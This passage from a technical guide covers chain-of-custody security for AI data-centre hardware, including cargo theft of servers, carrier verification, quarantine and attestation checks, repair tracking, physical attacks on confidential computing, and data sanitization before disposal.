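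The contract should allow the buyer to X-ray and open a stated number of units without voiding the warranty, and say who pays for any that the tests destroy. It should also let the buyer hold back part of the payment until the machines pass inspection. Otherwise the buyer may find a problem and have no practical way to make the supplier deal with it.

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues also recommend buying from several suppliers where feasible, so that one compromised company can't affect everything. This is realistic for carriers and rack assemblers but much harder for accelerators, and they accept that market constraints may force a buyer to rely on other protections. They mention one attractive option, the US government's Trusted Foundry programme for chip manufacturing, but private companies can use it only when they work for the government.

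### How thieves take lorryloads

In October 2026, NBC reported that thieves had stolen over $100 million worth of computing and related equipment in transit since June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. The article's text does not support the "hundreds of millions" in its headline. One theft in Reno, Nevada, accounted for $38 million. The stolen goods included servers, memory, drives, routers and cable. According to Tom's Hardware, NBC does not mention GPUs by name, but servers bound for AI projects likely contained some.

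Frankel (2026) reported in The Washington Post on an earlier case that more clearly involved AI hardware. A lorry's GPS tracking stopped about an hour outside El Paso, Texas, and the trailer turned up days later in California without its load of 40 AI server racks and 108,230 memory modules, worth $31 million.

These thefts rely on deception more than force. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment*, another account of NBC's report, describes how criminals use phishing to take over the accounts of freight brokers, the firms that match loads with carriers. They then bid on real shipments under the broker's name. The driver who collects the goods may be an accomplice using a false identity, or may not know that the job is a theft.

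Thieves can also use force once a shipment is on the road. IBTimes UK describes a $13 million load of server equipment bound for Georgia with an escort that included off-duty police officers. A car hit the escort vehicle, forcing the escorts to stop, and the lorry drove on and disappeared. Thieves took a $10 million load bound for Texas in the same way. Someone had apparently falsified that lorry's position in its tracking app.

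Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* (2026) recounts that WIRED had described two very similar attacks in August. They may be the same thefts, since both reports quote the private investigator Gerardo Pachuca, although the destinations differ. Five law enforcement agencies did not confirm WIRED's account, but two freight-security specialists did. Investigators believe the lorry drivers were involved. Both thefts also involved carrier registration numbers that had recently changed hands, which lets criminals exploit an established company's reputation.

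Overall cargo theft figures suggest that thieves have become more selective. *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026), by the insurance data company Verisk, counts 677 incidents in the United States and Canada in the second quarter of 2026, 26 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Estimated losses nevertheless rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million. A few very large thefts strongly influenced these totals, so they are a poor guide to the risk to a typical shipment. AI equipment also accounts for only a small part of cargo theft, according to FreightWaves' *Cargo thieves are following the AI boom*.

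An operator should still take the risk seriously because so much value fits in one lorry. Tom's Hardware gives a US price of roughly $550,000 for Nvidia's DGX B300 server, so 24 of them would be worth about $13.2 million. The same server sells for more than $1.1 million in China, where US export controls make it scarce. Stolen goods usually sell at a steep discount, but these servers can sell for twice the retail price. Verisk nevertheless finds that computer loads worth several million dollars often travel as ordinary dry freight.

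### Protecting the load between two docks

Choosing the right carrier is the first protection. As well as confirming that the carrier's registration number is valid, the shipper should check who owns the carrier, how long they have owned it, and whether its insurance and contact details have changed recently. The best choice is usually a carrier the shipper already knows, under a contract that forbids subcontracting the load.

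The shipper then has to make sure that the lorry at the gate belongs to that carrier. An email from the carrier's real address proves little if criminals control the account. The Trucker's *Coal for Christmas* (2025) reports Verisk's advice to confirm every pickup by calling a number already on file. Verisk (2026) has since warned that criminals also compromise business phone systems, so even a call to that number may not reach the real carrier.

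For a load worth millions, the shipper should confirm the pickup through at least two independent channels. For example, the carrier could send the driver's name, photograph and vehicle registration through its usual system, and a named manager could confirm them by phone with a one-time code that the two companies exchanged in person. Dock staff release the crate only if the driver, the vehicle and the code all match. A clerk who expects to be blamed for every delay will eventually release a load to the wrong lorry, so dock staff also need permission to keep a genuine driver waiting.

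Thieves can still act after these checks end at the factory gate. Verisk notes that a criminal who changes the delivery address after pickup bypasses any control that covers only the choice of carrier. The simplest answer is a rule against changing the destination in transit. If a road closure or a full warehouse forces a change, two named people at the shipper should approve it and call the driver themselves.

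Avoiding holiday weekends, when sites are empty, may not make a shipment safer. Verisk examined 273 thefts around the US Labor Day weekend from 2021 to 2025 and found that 194 took place on the four working days around it and 79 on the three days of the weekend. The likely reason is that thieves who collect a load under a false name need staff to deceive and open offices to call, and staff are easier to deceive when they are hurrying on a Friday afternoon. Parked trailers are still easier to steal over the weekend, when fewer people are around.

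The sender should photograph the seal on the load and send its number to the recipient separately, since a thief could replace the seal. Seals help against tampering and the theft of single boxes, but not against the theft of the whole lorry.

Tracking helps with that if it doesn't depend on the driver. In the Texas case, the false position came through a tracking app. A tracker hidden in the crate and another on the trailer, each reporting directly to the shipper, would give two positions to compare with the app's. Staff should treat any disagreement or missing report as an alarm and act quickly, because a lorry at 90 km/h covers 22 kilometres in 15 minutes.

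Trackers have helped recover stolen loads. In *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware*, Kundu describes a trailer of copper wire that police traced to a yard near Chicago. Thieves had changed its number plate, but the embedded tracker kept transmitting.

An escort can deter strangers from attacking the lorry, but it can't do much if the driver is one of the thieves. A single escort car is also easy to separate from the load, so operators that pay for escorts should use two escort vehicles. They should also check the driver as carefully as they would without an escort.

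Splitting a shipment between lorries limits the loss from any one theft, which could otherwise delay a whole cluster or exceed the insurance limit. If each lorry has the same chance *p* of theft, sending goods worth *V* in one lorry gives an expected loss of *p* × *V*. Sending half in each of two lorries gives the same expected loss, 2 × *p* × *V*/2. Smaller loads may also attract less attention from thieves who look for the most valuable ones.

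The last weak point is the handover. FreightWaves' *Semi-trailer with $15M in Apple products, semiconductors stolen in Nevada* (2025) describes a trailer that arrived after hours at a smaller carrier's warehouse in Reno. The site had no fence or guards, and no employee was there to receive the load, according to an unnamed source. Thieves drove in with their own tractor unit, hooked up the trailer and left. Police found the trailer empty several days later.

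A custody record would have exposed the problem before the theft, because nobody could have signed for the trailer. The driver should stay with the load until a named person has checked the seal and signed. If the lorry will miss the receiving hours, it should wait at a guarded site that both companies chose in advance.

Police sometimes recover stolen equipment, such as the $550,000 worth of network switches built for Meta that Tom's Hardware mentions. Because nobody knows who handled the equipment while it was missing, it should go back to the manufacturer for a full inspection or be used only for work that involves no weights or keys. Putting it straight into a protected hall would defeat the purpose of the custody record.

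### Quarantine and inspection

New equipment should go from the dock to a locked quarantine room with no connection to the production network. It stays there until it has passed every check. The room has to be large enough, or staff will start moving unchecked racks into the hall:

spaces needed = racks arriving per day × days in quarantine

If ten racks arrive each day and the checks take three days, the room needs 30 spaces, plus some for racks that fail.

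The receiving clerk first compares the seal number and the condition of the crate with the previous entry in the custody record. A dent is usually harmless, but the clerk should photograph it and tell the inspector where to look. If the seal is broken or has the wrong number, the crate stays closed until somebody has spoken to the sender and the carrier.

After opening the crate, the inspector scans every serial number and compares it with the manufacturer's signed list. A missing number may mean the factory packed the wrong unit. A number that already belongs to another machine in the building is more serious, because two genuine devices should never share one.

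A duplicate may indicate a counterfeit, such as an old or weaker module with a new label. NIST's guidance in the SL5 draft lists manufacturers, vendors and contractors among the possible sources of counterfeits, so buying through an official channel reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The draft recommends using lists of prequalified bidders and manufacturers. An operator that finds a counterfeit should keep it as evidence and report it to the supplier and to an outside body, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

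An operator that buys from an unfamiliar broker also risks receiving stolen goods, which can be genuine products. IBTimes UK reports that investigators believe some stolen components enter grey markets. The operator should give the manufacturer each unit's serial number and ask who first bought it and whether anyone has reported it stolen.

Inspectors look for physical changes that a serial number can't reveal. Thiergart and colleagues call for X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests before critical hardware enters service, and periodically afterwards. An X-ray is most useful when the inspector can compare it with one of a known good unit. But manufacturers sometimes change a minor part during a production run, so an unfamiliar component isn't necessarily suspicious. The bill of materials should list such revisions, which is one reason to require it in the contract.

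### How many units to test

The SL5 draft requires organisations to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests should confirm that memory isolation blocks access by the host, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. The draft doesn't specify the sample size.

A small sample is enough for faults that every unit shares. If the design of the memory isolation is defective, the tester can find the defect in the first unit. A small sample is very poor at finding a few altered units among many good ones. If a delivery of *N* units contains *k* altered ones and the operator tests *n* at random, the chance of missing them all is approximately:

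(1 − n/N)ᵏ

If ten of 1,000 units have been altered and the operator tests a random sample of 50, the chance that the sample misses all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The operator would need to test about 260 units to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one unit had been altered, a sample of 50 would have a 5 per cent chance of including it. These figures assume that the test always recognises an altered unit, which is optimistic.

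A sensible plan is to run quick tests on every unit and slow or destructive ones on a sample. Checking the seal and serial number takes a minute or two, and attestation is largely automatic. The operator may also X-ray every machine that will hold weights or keys, since there are few of them.

### How attestation identifies a device

Attestation tests whether a device holds the right private key and which firmware it is running. The details vary between products, but the usual sequence is as follows:

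1. During manufacture, the chip receives a unique private key. Thiergart and colleagues give the example of keys in electronic fuses, tiny links inside the chip that the manufacturer sets permanently. The host computer cannot read the key.
2. The manufacturer issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device of a particular model. Anyone who has the manufacturer's own public key, known as the root key, can check the certificate.
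3. When the device starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of firmware before running it. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
4. The operator's checking computer, or verifier, sends the device a new random number.
5. The device signs the random number together with the measurements:

   signed statement = Sign(private key, random number + measurements)

6. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature, the random number and the measurements. It then compares the fingerprint of the public key with the one in the custody record.

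The random number prevents somebody from replaying a statement that the device made before its firmware changed. The comparison with the custody record is just as important, because without it any genuine accelerator of the right model with approved firmware would pass, including one swapped for the unit the operator bought.

Many failures have harmless explanations, so staff need to know what each one might mean.

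| Check that fails | Possible harmless cause | Possible serious cause |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The verifier has an outdated copy of the manufacturer's certificates | A counterfeit |
| Signature or random number | The device restarted during the test | Somebody replayed an old statement |
| Measurements | The factory installed a newer firmware version | Somebody altered the firmware |
| Key fingerprint | The factory replaced a faulty module after sending the list | Somebody swapped the module in transit |

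In all four cases, the tray should stay in quarantine while the operator asks the manufacturer for an explanation. The operator should use contact details it already has, not a number from the delivery papers. If the manufacturer did replace a module, it should issue a corrected, signed list, because an explanation over the phone isn't enough to update the custody record.

The verifier should be a separate computer that never runs ordinary work. It should test one tray at a time over a direct connection, because a valid response over a network doesn't show which physical module produced it. A site with no outside connections also needs its own copies of the manufacturer's certificates, the list of withdrawn certificates and the approved measurements. Staff have to keep these current, or legitimate deliveries will start to fail verification.

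Accelerators differ in how much of their security can be verified without relying on other hardware. According to the SL5 draft, memory isolation and code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected environment in the server's main processor. An inspector who receives such a machine therefore has to attest the processor as well as the accelerators. The draft cites Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, as a way to protect an accelerator without trusting the processor. Before ordering each new generation, buyers should ask whether its protections depend on the processor.

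### Platform certificates

Attestation of a single chip does not identify the other components on the board. A platform certificate fills part of this gap by listing the components in a machine, with their makers, models and serial numbers. The company that assembled the machine signs the certificate. The certificate also refers to the identity key of a security chip on the board, often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), so nobody can pass off the list as belonging to a different machine.

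At receipt, the inspector checks the signature on the list and has the TPM prove that it holds the matching key. Software then inventories the components it can detect and compares them with the list. If the certificate for TR-2041 lists four accelerators and two network cards, but one card's serial number doesn't match, the inspector knows which part to examine. When the operator later makes a legitimate replacement, somebody has to issue an additional certificate or update the custody record, and repeat the checks.

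A server's platform certificate may not list every accelerator in the server or include the accelerators' own keys, so the purchase contract should require both. If the manufacturer can't provide such a certificate, its signed list of serial numbers and key fingerprints serves much the same purpose, but the operator has to use its own software to check the delivered hardware against the list.

### What attestation misses

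All of these electronic checks can miss an added part that isn't visible to the inventory software. If somebody attaches a small recording device to a cable inside the tray, the accelerator still has its genuine key and firmware, so its attestation is valid. The software's list of components also still matches the platform certificate, because neither includes the device. Only physical inspection might find it.

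Attestation also gives no assurance about what happened before the manufacturer installed the key. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism. The altered chip would still receive a real key and certificate. If factory equipment creates the keys and copies them into the chips, somebody at the factory might also keep a copy. A chip that generates its own key avoids the copying risk, and buyers can ask which method the manufacturer uses.

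The measurements only identify which firmware is running, so firmware with a serious flaw passes as long as the manufacturer has approved it. A genuine but used accelerator may also pass as new, so the inspector should look for worn connectors and signs of cleaning.

The SL5 draft calls for chip providers to use anti-tamper measures throughout design, manufacturing and integration, but an operator has few ways to confirm that they do. It can send a few units to an independent laboratory for destructive analysis and compare the results with the manufacturer's documents. It can also make targeting harder by choosing at random, after delivery, which machines go into the most sensitive hall. If an attacker has altered one unit in a delivery of 1,000 and the hall needs 100, the altered unit has a one in ten chance of being placed there.

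## Tracking parts through repair and replacement

A delivery is relatively easy to document because the operator knows the date and can leave the crate shut until an inspector is free. Once installed, the hardware may spend years in a rack that technicians open at short notice, often at night, to get a machine running again. Every repair inside a machine breaks a seal, and many require a technician to handle a loose part. Repairs therefore create far more opportunities for gaps in the custody record than the original delivery does.

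The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes no controls from the maintenance family of SP 800-53, so an operator has to write its own repair procedures.

### How many parts leave the racks

If an operator has 100,000 accelerators and replaces 5 per cent of them a year, it removes 5,000 a year, or about 14 a day. If each one changes hands five times on its way to the vendor's repair bench, staff have to record 25,000 handovers a year, as well as the replacements. If they miss 1 per cent of those handovers, they leave 250 gaps in the record each year, or about five a week.

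The 5 per cent is an assumption. Most published figures count faults, which stop or spoil the work, rather than replacements. Many faults need no replacement. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarts could resolve 73 per cent. One bad part can also cause several faults before anyone finds it. Meta tracks training-failure rate and hardware-swap rate separately, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), a paper on its use of AMD accelerators.

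Fault counts can still give a rough idea of the replacement rate. Meta's training run for Llama 3, a model from 2024, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). Glenn K. Lockwood reproduces Meta's breakdown, which attributes 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory, or 220 in total. If each of these had led Meta to replace a different GPU, the annual replacement rate would have been:

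220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9 per cent

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, and faults in the GPUs or their memory caused 214 of the 678 interruptions. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the same calculation gives 3.3 per cent a year. Including all faults in devices on the servers' internal PCIe connections, only some of which were GPUs, raises this to 5.2 per cent. The assumed 5 per cent is therefore plausible, although neither job's figures measure replacements.

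Some fleets have had much higher failure rates. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a failure rate of about 0.3 per GPU a year, based on the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019. At that rate, the example fleet would have 30,000 removals a year, or 82 a day. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM encountered hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI systems, and that many of the failures needed vendor repair. An operator with new or unfamiliar hardware should plan its parts store for several times the expected number of removals.

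### Diagnosis and removal

Tray TR-2041 from the previous section is now in rack B-07. One of its four accelerators, AC-318, starts reporting errors on its links to the others. The operator moves the work to another machine and opens a repair ticket.

The system should save the diagnostic logs before anyone restarts or touches the machine. *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck et al., 2026) describes how Meta does this for a network card it designed for its general-purpose servers. When a repair involves the card, Meta's system automatically collects logs through two independent channels, the server and its baseboard management controller, and attaches them to the repair ticket. If the server is dead, the controller can usually still provide logs. For custody, the logs provide evidence that the part was faulty without relying on the word of the person who wants to remove it.

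An accelerator that reports a fault may be healthy. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that faults on the links between GPUs came mostly from the switch chips connecting them. Gupta and colleagues found that automated diagnosis identified the true cause in only 49.2 per cent of cases for Meta's own card and 31.4 per cent for a vendor's card. Two software and compatibility problems accounted for about 60 per cent of the repairs to Meta's card. Technicians should therefore save the logs, then try a restart before they open anything.

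Another common remedy is reseating, or taking a part out and pushing it back into its slot. This solved the problem 63.2 per cent of the time for Meta's card and 38.8 per cent for the vendor's. Somebody has to open the machine and handle the part, but every serial number stays the same. A custody record that lists only replacements will omit reseats, so technicians should log them too.

If AC-318 has to come out, the work order lists its serial number, its slot and the serial number of its replacement, AC-902. Two technicians scan both labels at the rack before they remove anything. If a label doesn't match the order, they stop, because they may have the wrong tray or the record may already be wrong. They put AC-318 in a bag with a numbered seal and take it straight to the parts store. If the storekeeper doesn't sign for it within a set time, such as 30 minutes, the system alerts a supervisor.

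### Storage, return and readmission

A failed accelerator needs the same protection as a working one. Diagnosis is often wrong, so a module labelled "failed" may work perfectly and be worth nearly as much as a new one. A dishonest technician could also report good modules as faulty to steal them if the site guards its scrap less carefully than its stock. To prevent this, someone other than the person who removed the module should retest it on an isolated bench. Supervisors can then check how often each technician removes healthy modules. They should compare that rate with other technicians' rates, not with zero, because honest staff will also remove many healthy modules.

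If the fault is real, the operator erases everything stored on the module (the next section explains how) and sends the module to the vendor, with the same precautions as for a delivery. If the vendor repairs AC-318 and sends it back, the operator needs a signed list of the parts and firmware the vendor changed.

The vendor often keeps the module and sends a replacement. The operator should then close AC-318's record with the vendor's signed receipt and open a new record for the replacement. Staff sometimes just change the serial number on the old record, which saves a few minutes but gives the replacement the old module's history.

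Returned and exchanged modules go through the same quarantine as new ones. NIST's inspection guidance, which the SL5 draft reproduces, covers components that have left areas the organisation controls. A repaired module has spent weeks in a workshop the operator can't see, and anyone there could learn which customer it was going back to.

The module also has to work. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators on Microsoft's cloud in which many training jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, a sign that some machines were already faulty when the jobs started. Its operators now validate machines before giving them work and again after a repair. An operator can run these tests during quarantine, alongside the security checks.

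Some faulty machines produce wrong answers without reporting any error. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers, and the investigations took from hours to several days. Meta now runs the same training steps on different servers and compares the results, which should be identical. This is a good test to run before returning a machine to service, because attestation would not catch such a fault.

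*SIGMA* also illustrates how network names can mislead record-keepers. When a server breaks down, the cloud provider moves the customer's virtual machine to a healthy server. The virtual machine looks unchanged in the customer's software but now runs on different hardware. Custody records should therefore identify machines by serial numbers and identity keys, never by network names.

### Permitted states and gaps

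At any moment, each part should be in exactly one state, and the record-keeping software should refuse changes that the rules don't permit.

| State | What it means | Permitted next states |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantined | In a locked room with no connection to production | Spare, if it passes every check; failed; retired |
| Spare | Sealed in the parts store, ready to use | Installed, under a work order |
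| Installed | Working in a known slot | Suspect |
| Suspect | Still in its slot but doing no production work | Installed in the same slot, if the repair succeeds and the checks pass; failed |
| Failed | Sealed and separate from good stock | At vendor; quarantined, if the bench test finds no fault; retired |
| At vendor | With a named company that has signed for it | Quarantined, when it returns; retired, if the vendor keeps it |
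| Missing | Nobody can show where it is | Quarantined, if somebody finds it |
| Retired | Destroyed, sold or permanently with the vendor | None |

Any part except a retired one can also become quarantined or missing at any time. A part can enter a slot only from the spare state, and can become a spare only by passing quarantine. A module returned from the vendor therefore can't go straight into a rack, even if it is needed urgently.

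A part with a gap in its custody goes to quarantine for inspection, even if everyone believes they know what happened. Software can find most gaps by checking that the person releasing a part is the one who last signed for it. A broken seal, a wrong seal number or an unexplained delay also counts as a gap. A technician who forgot to sign can add a late entry, which may help the inspector decide where to look. The inspection still goes ahead, because otherwise anyone could close a gap by writing a plausible note.

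The rule is practical as long as gaps are rare. With 250 gaps a year and three days of quarantine for each, about two parts are waiting at any time (250 × 3 ÷ 365). With 2,500 gaps, about 20 would be waiting, and staff would be tempted to invent signatures to keep the number down. If gaps suddenly disappear, managers should check whether handovers have improved or staff are inventing signatures.

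An installed part is harder to quarantine because removing it may disturb other work. The operator can stop using the tray for anything involving weights or keys, then remove it for inspection at the next planned pause. If the inspection can't rule out tampering, the operator can still use the part for less sensitive work.

### Parts that inventories miss

Many companies keep equipment lists mainly for accounting, so the lists cover expensive items that have asset tags. Custody records also have to cover cheap parts that can read or change data.

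Spares are easy to lose because they aren't connected to anything. Software detects within minutes when somebody takes an accelerator out of a running machine, but if somebody takes one from a shelf, the loss may go unnoticed until a technician needs the part. People who don't work in the parts store should count its stock regularly, checking seal numbers as well as the number of boxes.

Cables fail often enough that operators need a procedure for replacing them. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's finding that 0.057 per cent of the links between network cards and the switches above them fail each month. With one such link for each of 100,000 accelerators, that makes 57 failures a month. Many network cables carry a serial number that software can read. For those that don't, the operator can keep a record for each sealed batch, issue cables only against a work order, and throw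 away any cable that technicians remove, because a used cable with no history isn't worth inspecting.

Network cards deserve nearly as much care as accelerators. The Foundation for American Innovation lists network cards, switches and their firmware among the components that add to what an operator has to trust. Gupta and colleagues describe a timing error in the firmware of Meta's network card that occasionally wrote data to the wrong place in the server's memory and silently corrupted a storage service. Meta needed two to three weeks to trace the fault to the card and reproduce it reliably. An attacker who installed an altered card could try to cause the same kind of damage.

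Management controllers are the easiest parts to overlook because they often sit on the main circuit board. When a technician replaces the board, the controller changes too, but the work order may list only the board. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an analysis of Nvidia's protections for data in use, lists the controller as one way an attacker might interact with a GPU's configuration. After replacing a board, staff should record the new controller's identity and firmware version and give it new passwords. The controller may also report the tray's sensor readings and serial numbers, so an altered controller could hide other changes. At least one check should therefore use a method that doesn't rely on the controller, such as attestation or a handheld scanner.

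### How serial numbers reveal a swap

The parent field in the custody record links the parts into a tree. For example, rack B-07 contains tray TR-2041, which contains four accelerators and two network cards. Each part has one parent at a time, and each slot holds one part.

A repair should change the tree only as the work order specifies. The order for tray TR-2041 is to replace AC-318 with AC-902, so software inventories taken before and after the repair should differ by one accelerator. Suppose they differ by two, because AC-316 is also missing and AC-550 is in its slot. The custody record lists AC-550 in another tray, TR-1777, in rack D-02.

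Staff should look in TR-1777 next. If AC-316 is there, a technician may have swapped the two modules to see whether the fault moved with one of them. This is a common way to find a fault, but the work order should have allowed it, and both modules now have gaps in their custody records. If the slot in TR-1777 is empty or holds an unknown module, AC-316 is missing and the operator should treat it as a possible theft. An inventory of TR-2041 alone would not have revealed the problem, because it would have shown four working accelerators.

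The comparison is easier if all the data is in one place. *Aurora* (2025), a paper on a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, describes a central database that combines the current component inventory with firmware versions, failures and maintenance work. An operator can search such a database for every part that changed without a matching repair.

Serial numbers can't reveal a change to a part that doesn't have one, such as a connector or a small chip on a board. NIST's guidance in the SL5 draft suggests that customised components make substitutions easier to detect. For instance, an operator could engrave its own mark on each tray.

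### Seals, sensors, inspection and repeat attestation

Each of these checks detects something different.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered seal | Somebody has opened an enclosure since the last look | When it happened, who did it and what they changed |
| Chassis sensor | A cover opened at a particular time | What happened inside; openings while the sensor had no power |
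| Physical inspection | Added, missing or altered parts that an inspector can see | Changes inside a chip; anything done after the inspection |
| Repeat attestation | A different identity key or different firmware | Added hardware that leaves the key and firmware alone |

Seals work best on things that stay shut for a long time, such as spares and returned parts. On a tray that technicians open every month, a broken seal is normal, and staff will stop checking it. A chassis sensor suits that tray better because the operator can check each opening against a work order. If the sensor loses power while the tray is out of the rack, two people should watch the tray or it should go back into quarantine.

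After a repair, one technician can inspect the open tray against photographs of a known good one, and a second technician can then close and seal it. The operator repeats the attestation before the tray returns to work, because an earlier result applies only to the hardware and firmware present at the time.

The example fleet has 25,000 trays of four accelerators. If an inspector needed ten minutes per tray, the weekly inspections that RAND suggests for SL5 would take about 4,170 hours a week, the full-time work of 104 people, or 208 with two-person integrity. They would also give people a reason to open every tray every week. Under the NIST control in the draft, an organisation can inspect at random, at a fixed frequency or when something suggests a need. For a large fleet, random inspections plus one after every unexplained opening are more realistic. A small facility that holds only finished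 models could inspect every machine.

### Physical attacks on running machines

Confidential computing protects data while a machine is processing it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The server's main processor runs the customer's software in an isolated area that the operator's software can't read. The hardware encrypts the links from the processor to the GPUs and between the GPUs. The GPU releases the session keys only after attestation succeeds.

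A customer may use this technology because it doesn't want to trust the operator, but someone with physical access to the machine can defeat the protection. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), researchers disclosed two practical attacks in 2025 that extract secrets from protected memory after somebody attaches a device inside the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one processor maker's version of the technology, lists both among the papers of a leading academic security conference in 2026.

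The two attacks target the server's main memory, not the memory inside an accelerator. They still matter for accelerators because *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* concludes that compromising the protected area on the main processor effectively undermines the GPU's protection too. It also notes that sophisticated physical attacks on the GPU itself, such as opening the chip package, are outside Nvidia's threat model, meaning Nvidia doesn't claim to defend against them.

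Researchers draw different conclusions from this. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that threat models for confidential computing should include physical access. *TEE Anchor* points out that the attacks require physical access to the machine, so a tightly guarded data centre resists them better. That argument is good for outsiders but much weaker for technicians, who open these machines every day with permission. Better hardware would help with both, but an operator can't add it to the accelerators it already owns.

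Until then, protecting data in use depends partly on controlling access to the rack. If somebody has opened a rack without a work order, a valid attestation alone doesn't justify sending weights to the machines inside. The operator can enforce this by making the system that releases decryption keys check the custody record first. A machine would receive keys only if it passes attestation, all its parts are recorded as installed, and nobody has opened it since its last inspection. A customer that rents machines should ask for the same condition in its contract, along with proof of when technicians opened the machines.

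Thiergart and colleagues suggest that accelerators could also respond to tampering by wiping sensitive data. This would protect cryptographic keys even if no guard arrived in time. However, a mistake during repairs could also trigger the wipe, so staff should remove the keys before they open the machine.

### What quarantine costs

An accelerator sits idle while it is in quarantine. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a simplified model to estimate that a large AI data centre costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year to own and run, including energy. At that rate, a rack of 72 accelerators drawing 120 kilowatts would cost about $1.02 million a year, or roughly $14,200 per accelerator, which is about $39 a day.

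Quarantining each of the 5,000 replacements for three days would therefore cost 5,000 × 3 × $39 = $585,000 a year. If each tray of four stood idle while it waited for its replacement, the cost would be about $2.3 million. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the cost of the whole fleet, which is around $1.4 billion a year on the same assumptions.

An operator can avoid most of the waiting by clearing spares through quarantine before it needs them. At 14 replacements a day and three days of checks, about 42 accelerators would be in quarantine at any time, but no tray would wait for one. Repairs are often slow for other reasons. Gupta and colleagues report average repair times of 125.5 hours for Meta's network card and 197.9 hours for the vendor's. In the cluster that *SIGMA* describes, automation cut the time for detecting faults and validating machines from 55.5 hours to 5.0, but those figures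 exclude the repair itself, which depends on an outside company's schedule. A few hours of security checks add little to these delays, especially if staff do them while the machine waits for something else.

Pausing a whole training run costs much more than quarantining one accelerator. At the same rate, an hour's pause across 100,000 accelerators costs about $160,000. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an incident. If dealing with a suspicious tray means pausing the run, a shift manager will probably leave the tray running.

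Training methods that tolerate failures make this choice easier. Salpekar and colleagues divide a job into several copies that train on different data, so that when one machine fails, only its copy restarts and the others continue. In their tests with 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3. They designed the method for broken hardware, but an operator could also use it to withdraw a suspicious machine with about the same disruption. The security manager should have standing permission to withdraw a whole rack without asking the research team, since quarantining 72 accelerators for three days costs only about $8,400.

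## Erasing, reselling and destroying hardware

Hardware that the operator sells, exchanges or scraps leaves permanently, along with any data still on it, whereas a part sent for repair usually comes back. Before anything leaves, the operator has to know which parts of a server keep data without power.

### What a retired server still holds

Volatile memory loses its contents when the power goes off, while non-volatile memory keeps them. Manufacturers list both kinds in a statement of volatility for each product. Dell's 2021 *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, a GPU server, covers dozens of components. The table below combines its most important entries with parts it leaves out.

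| Component | What it can hold | Without power |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drives | Checkpoints, training data, logs, the operating system | Keeps it |
| Management controller's flash (8 GB in Dell's server) | Firmware, drivers, settings | Keeps it |
| Storage controller's backup flash (8 GB) | Data on its way to the drives when the power failed | Keeps it |
| Trusted Platform Module | Encryption keys | Keeps it |
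| Front-panel flash | The server's service tag and a copy of its event log | Keeps it |
| Network cards | Firmware and settings | Keeps it |
| Main memory | Anything the server was working on | Loses it |
| Accelerator memory | Part of the model's weights | Loses it |

The storage controller's backup flash is easy to miss. It preserves cached data during a power cut, so if a server loses power and never restarts, fragments of files may remain on the controller card after a technician has removed every drive.

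Dell's list omits optional components unless they are soldered to the motherboard, and it doesn't mention GPUs. An operator therefore needs separate statements of volatility for its accelerators and network cards, and may have to ask for them. In *Letter of Vloatility*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user who requested statements for two network cards was told that NVIDIA doesn't normally publish them and to open a support case. Asking is easier before buying, because the supplier still wants the order.

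Accelerator memory is a form of DRAM, the same basic technology as a computer's main memory. NVIDIA gives "Power off" as the way to clear the DRAM in Jetson Thor, a small module for robots and similar machines. Data-centre accelerators use a different type of DRAM, but it also needs constant power to keep its contents. Data can survive for seconds or even minutes after power is cut, and longer if the chips are cold, but it will be gone long before a module reaches a buyer. Powering off does not erase the whole module, because an accelerator keeps its firmware and identity key in non-volatile storage.

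Some statements also explain how to erase each component. Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* for one of its ordinary servers has a column for user data and another for the clearing procedure. Nutanix, which sells data-centre systems, uses similar columns and marks the management controller's firmware as holding no user data. A "no" in the user data column can be misleading, because a manufacturer may not count an administrator's password or a network address as user data.

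### Clear, purge and destroy

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the second revision of SP 800-88, NIST's general guide to erasing storage, and the first since 2014. It became final on 26 September 2025. According to NIST, it concentrates on how an organisation should run a sanitization programme. For most techniques it refers readers to IEEE 2883, an engineering standard for erasing storage, National Security Agency specifications, or another standard the organisation has approved. An operator will therefore need one of those documents as well.

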